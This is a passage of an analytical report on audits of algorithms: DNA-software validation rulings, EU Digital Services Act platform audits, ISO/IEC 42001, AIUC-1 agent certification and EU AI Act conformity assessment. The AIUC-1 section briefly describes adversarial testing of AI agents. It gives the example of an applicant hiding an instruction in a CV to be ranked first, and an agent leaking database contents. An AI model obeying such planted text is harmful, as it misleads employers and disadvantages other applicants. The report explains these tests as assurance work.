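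Other courts have reasoned similarly. In 2019, a California court excluded results from a program called Bullet because the mixture might have had five contributors and the laboratory had validated the program for four. In March 2025, a New York federal court excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six relatives had used. According to a summary of *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, the court cited gaps in the laboratory's capability and the prosecution's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts. The court also considered the evidence irrelevant and prejudicial. The government has appealed.

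Courts do not exclude results merely because analysts often miscount the contributors to a sample. In 2020, a Minnesota court found STRmix valid for a four-person mixture even though, according to prosecutors in the Ortiz case, the laboratory's error rates in counting contributors were 55% to 65%. Curiel distinguished the Minnesota case because little about its sample suggested an undercount. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) denied a motion to exclude STRmix results.

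Compliance with ASB 018 has helped prosecutors too. In *United States v. Anderson*, Brann (2023) admitted a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion from TrueAllele, a rival program. Federal judges consider the existence of standards, among other factors, when they decide whether scientific evidence is reliable. To show compliance, the prosecution submitted a paragraph-by-paragraph document that TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, had written. A later version, Cybergenetics' *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* (2023), is nine pages long. The defence argued that TrueAllele breached one provision, on testing with new data. The judge examined the provision's wording, found no breach, and counted compliance in favour of admission.

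An appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) held that expert evidence has to be reliable enough to put before a jury, a lower standard than correctness. He wrote that analysts' discretion, including over the number of contributors, "is not a dealbreaker".

If Jin and colleagues are right about how little ASB 018 requires, a finding of compliance should have carried almost no weight. The finding may not have changed the outcome, because compliance was only part of one factor among five, and the prosecution also identified 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Relying on compliance is riskier when a laboratory has done much less testing but can cite the same standard.

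### How far the findings reach

The permissive reading shows how little a laboratory could do and still claim to meet the standard. Jin and colleagues did not ask accreditors how they interpret it, and a strict accreditor might have failed some of these audits. At least one laboratory seems to have read the standard more strictly. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists a state laboratory in Austin as only partly implementing ASB 018 from October 2023 to May 2025, with provisions on documentation and conformance outstanding. The researchers had counted the main documentation requirement as met if a report existed.

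Jin's team estimate that around a hundred American audit reports on STRmix should exist, but they found five of them in the only central public repository they knew of. Laboratories choose whether to upload their reports, so these five may not be typical. Their similarities are probably due in part to a reporting template from STRmix's developer.

Only the Maryland report claims compliance with ASB 018. Three of the others predate the standard, so it can't have caused their faults, but they show that a laboratory could keep its earlier practices and still comply.

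Two of the five researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. Krane was the defence expert in the Ortiz case and Adams testified for Anderson. The paper discloses this kind of work, and anyone can check its quotations against the public reports, but that work could influence the researchers' judgment of what counts as unsatisfactory.

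### The case for flexible wording

Laboratories differ in their equipment and caseloads. One that only analyses two-person mixtures would waste time testing five-person ones, and a fixed minimum for testing could be too high for simple samples and too low for difficult ones. The AAFS Standards Board similarly writes that approaches and data "will vary between laboratories". People are also more likely to adopt a standard that fits how they already work.

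The AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Standard 018, Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2018) records that, during drafting, a commenter objected that the standard would not apply retroactively to laboratories that had already validated their software. The final text only advises laboratories to review their earlier work. None of the laboratories with reports from before 2020 had added an updated one to the repository.

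Jin and colleagues accept that laboratories need discretion, but argue that standards can still set specific requirements. A standard can require each laboratory to state what error rate it would accept, precisely enough that a test could show it had missed that rate, without imposing the same rate on all of them. It can require each laboratory to state the range of mixtures it intends to handle, without making every laboratory test five-person mixtures. Jin and colleagues would also have standards specify who must do each task and the minimum that counts as doing it, and would have defence lawyers and independent scientists help draft them.

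This seems right if meant as a minimum. A laboratory could still set an easy target, such as missing no more than a fifth of true contributors, but a defence lawyer could then ask the analyst to justify that target in front of a judge.

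## European audits of large platforms' algorithms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Many of the duties that auditors check concern algorithms, such as the recommender systems that choose which posts or videos people see. Nineteen services published audit reports in the first round, in late 2024, and 23 did in the second, a year later. Companies were still publishing the third round in December 2026.

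The rules for these audits are much more detailed than those in New York's hiring law or the DNA standard. They require written criteria, a risk analysis and enough evidence for reasonable assurance. But some of the act's duties are vague, such as acting "without undue delay" or taking "proportionate" measures, and the audited company often supplies the definitions its auditor applies.

### What the rules require

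Under Article 37 of the act, the company chooses its auditor and, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes, pays for the audit. The auditor must be independent and can't have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit. The European Commission, which enforces the act against these companies, fixed the procedure in a separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). It has six main steps:

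1. The company describes its internal controls to the auditor and hands over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
2. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty. This depends on how likely a breach is, how likely the company's controls are to miss an error, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too.
3. Before testing starts, the auditor writes down the criteria for each duty, the size of error it will tolerate, and the tests it plans.
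4. The auditor examines the company's controls and looks for evidence of compliance itself.
5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and an opinion on all of them together.
6. The company responds to any recommendations in an implementation report.

A control might be a weekly check that users receive a notice when the platform removes their posts. The auditor can test whether staff carry out the check, and can look at a sample of removals to see whether the notices went out. The sample has to be representative, and the report has to justify the sample size.

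For every duty, the auditor has to test the company's controls and analyse information about compliance. It has to test compliance directly only if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. An auditor that finds the company's documents convincing may therefore never experiment with the recommender system.

A conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" still means that the company complied. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach reasonable assurance either way, they have to explain why in the report.

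### Three audits of the same recommender duty

Article 27(3) of the act requires platforms with several recommender options to let users switch between them at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked this in four first-round reports.

For YouTube, the accounting firm EY inspected recommendations before and after a settings change and determined that the user's choice influenced them. In two almost identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option was available and easy to reach. For TikTok, KPMG could not determine whether the settings had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

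According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG seems to have been the most careful auditor, since the duty applies all year and a single inspection shows only that a setting worked on that day. A negative conclusion still looks wrong, because the Commission's rules allow one only when the auditor is reasonably sure of a breach. An auditor who lacks evidence should normally give no conclusion.

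EY's YouTube report also gives no figure for how much the settings change recommendations, so a setting that altered one in a hundred could count as having an influence.

Auditors disclosed little about their samples. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY inspected "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. Auditors often accept a single test of an automated step, because software that works once should work the same way again. That assumption is reasonable for a confirmation of receipt but not for a recommender system, which keeps retraining on new data and shows each user something different.

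EY compared YouTube's code and documentation with the platform's published list of the main factors behind its recommendations, and found that they matched. But in the same report, EY gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. A reader can conclude from the YouTube report that the settings had some effect when EY checked, but not that the recommender system works as intended.

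Researchers have found problems that a review of documents could easily miss. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never posted a comment. Solarova's team specialises in testing algorithms with simulated users and wants platform audits to include such tests. The team read only the public versions of the four reports, so the confidential annexes may contain more testing.

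### Benchmarks from the audited company

In its Facebook report, EY used the text of the act as its criteria and added "Management's definition" where Meta, Facebook's owner, had provided one. For example, platforms have to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Meta defines as within 72 hours. They also have to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta starts suspending users at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block. If an auditor accepts that threshold and Facebook applies it consistently, the conclusion will be positive even if seven is far too many.

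The act also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Solarova and colleagues point out that the Facebook audit judged "reasonable certainty" by the user's stated age. By that test, a 13-year-old who signs up as 19 counts as an adult.

EY openly left legal interpretation to Meta. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel objects that Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the act, which is impossible without deciding what the act means. He argues that an auditor who leaves this to the company assesses compliance with the company's version of the act. He accepts that auditors would disagree more if they interpreted the act themselves, as lower courts do, but thinks the range of views would help settle what the duties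 require.

The auditors can reasonably reply that the Digital Services Act provides few criteria that different practitioners could apply consistently. Under ISAE 3000, the standard they follow, they are expected to use such criteria. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) describes the act's duties on risk as open to "broad and subjective interpretation" and calls for further guidance. If an auditor set its own stricter threshold, the Commission might also disagree with it.

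The Commission's rules partly support the auditors. They require the auditor to define its criteria "on the basis of" information that includes the company's benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as covering only compatible metrics, but the regulation's preamble makes that reading difficult. It recommends a conclusion of "positive with comments" when the auditor finds a company compliant by the company's own benchmarks but has remarks about them.

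Still, a preamble can't override the act. If an auditor believes a benchmark falls short of the legal duty, a comment isn't enough, because the company has not complied. Auditors can also find their own benchmarks. For example, when the consulting firm FTI audited X, it used published readability tests to judge whether the terms and conditions were in clear language.

Guidance from the regulator would remove some of the difficulty. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which platforms can no longer rely on self-declared age alone. The guidelines are not binding, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* suggests that companies could use them as benchmarks and auditors could challenge departures. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) found that most companies now compare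 their child-protection processes with the guidelines.

In the 2026 round, FTI found that Pornhub had failed in its duty to protect minors. It rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age verification would push people towards less safe sites. FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, before the guidelines became an established benchmark, so an auditor willing to interpret the act did not need to wait for them.

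### Systemic risks and missing conclusions

Articles 34 and 35 contain the act's broadest duties. Platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission's rules tell auditors to analyse whether the company identified the risks appropriately, and to compare how it dealt with those risks before and after introducing each measure.

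*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure. In its YouTube audit, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds Google used to rate each risk, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned them.

FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X's policy is to leave up more borderline posts but show them to fewer people. X treated this only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider the risks of leaving the posts up.

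The auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was investigating those companies. EY left 14 provisions without a conclusion in its Facebook audit for this reason, and KPMG left six in its TikTok audit. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this in many cases, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

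The stated reason is weak. Reasonable assurance does not require an auditor to see all the evidence that exists, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The Commission was also investigating X, yet FTI reached conclusions. An investigation is also a good reason to examine a platform more closely, and Holznagel argues that it should count towards the "reasonable doubts" that make testing compulsory.

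X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing in part that the Commission might eventually disagree with them. For the second round it hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Changing auditors is lawful, and other EU audit rules periodically require it to protect independence. X, however, replaced an auditor that had found breaches with one that could be expected to withhold judgement on the same duties.

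### Counting the conclusions

KPMG, which carries out some of these audits itself, counted the conclusions in the 23 second-round reports. The table gives the share of services with each result for six duties:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content, and how to challenge the decision (16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
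| Explaining the main factors behind recommendations (27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Protecting minors (28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assessing systemic risks (34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing systemic risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offering recommendations without profiling (38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors most often found breaches of the duty to send notices, which they can check against records and message templates. They commented extensively on the risk duties but rarely found breaches of them. The more likely reason seems to be that auditors struggle to say when a poor risk assessment becomes unlawful, though companies may instead be better at assessing risks to society than at sending notices on time.

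Auditors can also miss compliance problems even when a duty looks concrete. Campaign groups have complained that Facebook and Instagram do not preserve users' choice to turn off profiling. EY's first-round reports did not treat this as a problem, and Holznagel says this is because EY never worked out what an effective choice would require.

Of the 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion. A negative conclusion on a single duty is enough to cause this. If a service had 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, it would have a 95% chance of at least one. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

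Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but the three grades add up to 100% in each round, so the figures evidently leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. A company's results can therefore improve if its auditor withholds a conclusion that would have been negative. The second round also included four new services.

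In the second round of audits, two auditors reached different overall opinions in similar circumstances. BDO gave X a negative opinion because of the number of open investigations, while EY cited the same reason for giving Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion. The Commission's rules call for a negative overall opinion only when at least one conclusion on an individual duty is negative. None of BDO's was, so its opinion seems to depart from the rules.

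### Comparing audits with the Commission's decisions

Comparing auditors' conclusions with the Commission's later decisions could show how often auditors are wrong. So far there is little to compare, because auditors withheld conclusions on many of the duties that the Commission pursued.

KPMG's first-round audit of TikTok gave no conclusion on the duty to keep a public archive of advertisements. Compact reports that TikTok later made binding commitments to the Commission on advertising transparency, including a public archive with more detailed data. AliExpress's first-round audit gave no conclusion on its main risk duties. Scott and Jahangir report that the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

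In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advertising archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. The Commission had been investigating these matters since 2023, so BDO's policy would have kept BDO from reaching a conclusion on them in the report published shortly before the fine. FTI's negative conclusions on systemic risk would make a better test, but the Commission was still investigating the systemic-risk duties when Albert wrote in December.

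If auditors reached conclusions during investigations, the Commission's decisions would gradually show which audit firms and methods were reliable. Some auditors would turn out to be wrong, and regulators and readers need to know that too. The Commission could clarify the rules, and in December 2026 it began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the whole act, due by November 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* includes a non-exhaustive list of provisions that the evaluation will examine, and the audit requirement is not on it.

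## ISO certificates, agent certification and EU conformity assessment

The Digital Services Act gives the public an audit report with a conclusion on each duty. Companies that buy AI software usually have less to go on, often just a certificate on the vendor's website. Suppose a vendor sells a recruitment agent that ranks job applicants and answers their questions by chat. It might advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate and conformity with the EU AI Act. A buyer could easily take these for three endorsements of the same product, but they concern different things:

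| Attestation | What the assessor examines | Who the assessor is | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | An outside certification body | A certificate that lasts three years |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | An auditing firm, plus the company that wrote the scheme | A certificate based on a yearly audit |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | Usually the provider itself | A declaration and a CE mark |

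### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and checks an organisation uses to govern its AI. It applies to organisations that build AI and to those that only use it.

The organisation first chooses a scope, which can be everything it does with AI or only one product line or office. It then assesses its risks and the effects its systems could have on people, and decides which controls it needs. It lists them in a statement of applicability, along with its reasons for leaving out any of the 38 controls in the standard's annex. For example, a vendor that buys a finished model and never gathers training data could argue that it doesn't need the control on acquiring data.

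Many of these controls require the organisation to set its own rules. One requires it to define how it will test its AI systems and by what criteria, but the standard does not specify an error rate.

The certification body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under its 2015 edition, the first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the documents, check the proposed boundary, and ask whether the organisation has carried out internal audits and is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the management system works in practice. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

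The auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once in each of the next two calendar years. These visits are narrower than the first audit and cover the organisation's internal audits, complaints, earlier problems and a selection of other matters. A fuller audit follows before the certificate expires.

Auditors cannot read every record, so they take samples. Accreditation rules include a formula for organisations with many similar sites. In the first audit, the auditors visit at least the square root of the number of sites, so 25 offices would mean at least five visits. The formula is based on the number of sites, but one office may run dozens of models, so the audit team still has to choose which models to examine. At the closing meeting, the auditors must warn the organisation that their evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain, but a buyer who sees only the certificate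 does not get this warning.

Auditors grade an organisation's failure to meet a requirement as a major nonconformity if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as a minor one if it does not. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the organisation has fixed any major nonconformities. For minor ones, it only has to accept the organisation's plan for fixing them.

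ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement from the Estonian standards body, certifiers need the competence to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI, including on ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. Certifiers have issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates since 2024, so an early certificate may come from an audit team that nobody had checked against these requirements.

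This arrangement has stronger oversight than most in AI auditing. An accreditation body supervises the certifier, and the certifier cannot also sell advice on management systems. However, the organisation still chooses and pays its certifier, so the certifier has the usual incentive to be lenient.

### A certified company with a bad model

Suppose the recruitment vendor runs 40 models from one office, all inside the certificate's boundary, and its model for ranking applicants wrongly rejects a third of the qualified ones. If the auditors pick five models at random, they have an 88% chance of missing the ranking model. If they pick five others at random at each of the two surveillance visits, they will have looked at 15 models by the time the certificate is due for renewal, and the chance that they missed the ranking model is 63%.

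If the auditors do pick it, they may find nothing wrong. The vendor's procedure requires a test before release, and the vendor has chosen to allow a model to reject up to 40% of qualified applicants. The team ran the test, recorded 33%, and got the required signature. A good auditor would ask whether 40% is a sensible limit given what the vendor wrote about the model's effects on people, but the standard sets no figure that the auditors could hold the vendor to.

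Suppose the team also skipped two of its four quarterly checks on the model. One auditor might call this a minor nonconformity because the other 39 models had all their checks. Another might call it major because those checks are how the vendor is supposed to discover that a model is failing. If it is minor, the vendor can get its certificate with a plan to fix the problem. If it is major, the vendor has to fix the problem first. The buyer sees the same certificate either way, because certificates do not list nonconformities.

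None of this would mean the certifier had done its job badly. To prevent confusion, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids organisations from using the certifier's mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product conforms.

There is still a good argument for certifying organisations. A vendor may update its models every few weeks, and a test result applies only to the version tested. A vendor with working procedures should notice when a new version gets worse and act on it. This is a plausible prediction about how certified companies behave, but a certificate alone is not evidence that their models are better. Checking the prediction would mean comparing the models of certified and uncertified companies.

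### Testing an agent under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 deals more directly with what a product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025 to certify AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. *axigetik*, an AWS marketplace listing from a consultancy that helps companies prepare for certification, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

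In the first part of the assessment, an auditing firm examines the vendor's policies and operations. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation under the scheme, says the auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs. In the second part, according to Zeltser, AIUC itself runs technical tests, giving the agent thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, lists tests for hallucinations and for unauthorised tool calls, where an agent uses software or data it should not.

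The operational audit takes place once a year, and the technical tests at least once a quarter. For the recruitment vendor, the tests might show that an applicant can make the agent rank their CV first by hiding an instruction in it. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could easily miss that. However, an agent that resists every attack can still be poor at picking candidates.

Even testing with thousands of prompts leaves some risk. If 3,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the tester can rule out a success rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If an agent faces 100,000 attacks a year, about a hundred could still succeed. Real attackers also look for methods that work and repeat them, rather than choosing at random. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that the test scenarios come from real incidents, which makes them more relevant but favours known attacks.

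The vendor makes the most important choices about scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools, data flows and deployment context. If the vendor certifies a chat function without its connection to customers' personnel files, the certificate will not cover what most buyers install. Zeltser also warns that some safety and society controls involve judgement, and that a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

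AIUC updates the requirements every quarter, according to Sensiba. This makes sense because attack methods change quickly, but two agents certified a year apart may have met different requirements.

#### The combination with SOC 2

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced that they would offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe the offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

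SOC 2 is a long-established examination of companies that handle other companies' data. The company designs its own controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on whether they meet the AICPA's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months.

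An ordinary SOC 2 report might establish that only authorised staff can reach the recruitment vendor's database, but not normally whether the agent would reveal its contents to an applicant who words a request cleverly. AIUC-1 is meant to fill that gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination, with its quarterly retesting, a promising step towards more rigorous assessments, but adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent. Desai runs Schellman, the first auditing firm accredited for AIUC-1, so her firm stands to gain from the offering.

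The accountants who carry out the offering's SOC 2 examinations work under professional standards that predate AI agents, while AIUC-1 is about a year old. SOC 2's reputation is therefore no reason for a buyer to trust the newer tests. The SOC 2 criteria are also due to change, and the AICPA is taking comments on a new draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

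### Who pays for AIUC-1 and who profits

Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC began with $15 million from investors. Nat Friedman's fund NFDG led the round, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), citing a podcast, puts the total raised by September 2026 at $40 million. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects insurance for AI agents to be a $500 billion market by 2030.

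AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. The vendor chooses its auditing firm. The combined certification gives the AICPA's members a new service to sell, and some of them helped to design it. Partners at the accounting firm EisnerAmper worked on it, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

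Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders answer that they have reason to be strict, because they would lose money on claims if certified agents failed. Kvist also expects vendors that pass the audit to get better insurance terms, which would reward them for making their agents safer.

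The founders' answer is partly convincing, because a credit rating agency did not have to pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. But AIUC works with insurance partners, so the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. A young company may also care more about signing up customers this year than about claims several years from now. And insurance only deals with harm that leads to a claim. A qualified applicant who never learns that the agent misjudged her will not make one, so the insurer has little financial reason to look for that fault.

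Insurance could eventually provide a record of how often audits are wrong, which most audit methods lack. AIUC will see which certified agents cause losses and how large those losses are. If it published those figures alongside the test results, outsiders could check whether passing the tests predicts fewer failures.

Buyers have some influence over the scheme too. KPMG, which has had one of its own AI systems certified, is joining a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape AIUC-1. Many of them buy AI agents and would suffer from weak requirements. KPMG's position is more mixed, since it would also have an interest in defending its own certificate.

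Some vendors have several attestations. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for accounting firms, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Together they give a buyer more evidence than any one would, provided that all three cover the agent the buyer plans to use. But a company could have its headquarters certified under ISO/IEC 42001, its cloud service examined under SOC 2 and only one of its agents tested under AIUC-1.

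### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) regulates certain AI systems as "high-risk". Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, education or biometric identification. Others are part of products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system also has to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that these requirements have been met before the system goes on the market.

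For hiring tools and most other systems that are high-risk because of their use, the provider carries out a first-party assessment rather than having an independent audit. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

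A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Under Article 43 of the Act, only biometric systems may need one among the systems that are high-risk because of their use. For medical devices and similar products, the AI requirements become part of the existing product assessment, which often involves a notified body. Verma and colleagues describe a larger role, in which notified bodies evaluate high-risk systems in employment, education and many other fields.

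Where a notified body does take part, it can examine much more than a management-system auditor can. It reviews the provider's quality management and the particular system's technical documentation, and can have access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run its own.

Providers make several decisions that an outsider may never see. A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it has to document its reasons. New York employers similarly decide whether the hiring law covers their tool, but under the EU rules a tool that profiles applicants always counts as high-risk if it falls within the listed uses. The provider also chooses test data, decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and decides after an update whether the change is substantial enough to require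 a new assessment.

### Harmonised standards and the limits of an ISO certificate

Harmonised standards are supposed to make words such as "appropriate" more definite. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to prove that the system does not conform.

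The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. Even standards in all ten areas may leave some questions open. For example, a standard could specify how to measure a hiring tool's accuracy but leave the provider to decide how accurate the tool has to be.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this presumption. According to the Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission requested a new standard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own objectives for AI and its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas the Act fixes the main objective, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A vendor could therefore run a management system that fully meets ISO/IEC 42001 but does not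 pursue the Act's objective.

More basically, quality management is only one of the provider's duties, and most of the others concern the AI system itself. The recruitment vendor could follow a quality management standard written for the Act and still sell a tool that is not accurate enough. It could reuse many of the records and procedures from its ISO/IEC 42001 work, but it would still have to assess the tool.

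The new standard, EN 18286, was the first to be published in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. If so, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but they need other standards for requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

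### Late standards and later deadlines

The standards were behind schedule by April 2025, when *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably run into 2026. That October, the standards bodies took what they called exceptional measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026. One was to have a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later gave April 2027 as the expected date for several standards and reported that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they were not ready.

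The EU then moved the deadlines. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

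| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, explains that the Omnibus takes machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and that the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by August 2028.

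The new timetable could still be tight. According to Digital Policy Alert's dates, EN 18286 was published in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the last standards arrive in April 2027 and take as long, providers of hiring tools will have around five months to apply them before December. These providers can self-assess without the standards, but they then have to defend their own reading of the Act. The delay matters more for biometric systems, because their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission, and otherwise must use a notified body.

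As of December 2026, the recruitment vendor has no legal duty to carry out a conformity assessment. If it advertises its tool as compliant with the AI Act's high-risk rules, a buyer should ask what the tool was compared with and who made the comparison. Even after December 2027, the duty may not cover every tool, because the Act's grace period generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. An employer in 2029 could therefore be using an older hiring tool that nobody has assessed.

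### Surveys of audit readiness

Companies that sell audits also publish figures on audit readiness. Schellman surveyed 525 US professionals who work on AI in their organisations, and 74% believed that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. O'Bannon (2026) covered the results in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, whose headline continues "Only 27% Actually Are".

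The survey does not support that headline. The 27% are respondents who described their own governance programme as fully mature, and nobody audited any of them. An organisation can pass an audit without thinking its programme is fully mature. Schellman also has an interest in the result because it sells ISO certification and AIUC-1 audits. A gap between confidence and readiness gives organisations a reason to buy them.

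Only 57% of the survey's respondents said that their organisation had a formal AI governance policy. If the same people answered the question about passing an audit, at least 17% of them expected to pass without such a policy. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a documented AI policy, but the survey did not specify which audit it meant, so respondents may have had an easier one in mind.

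## Singapore's trials of testing deployed AI applications

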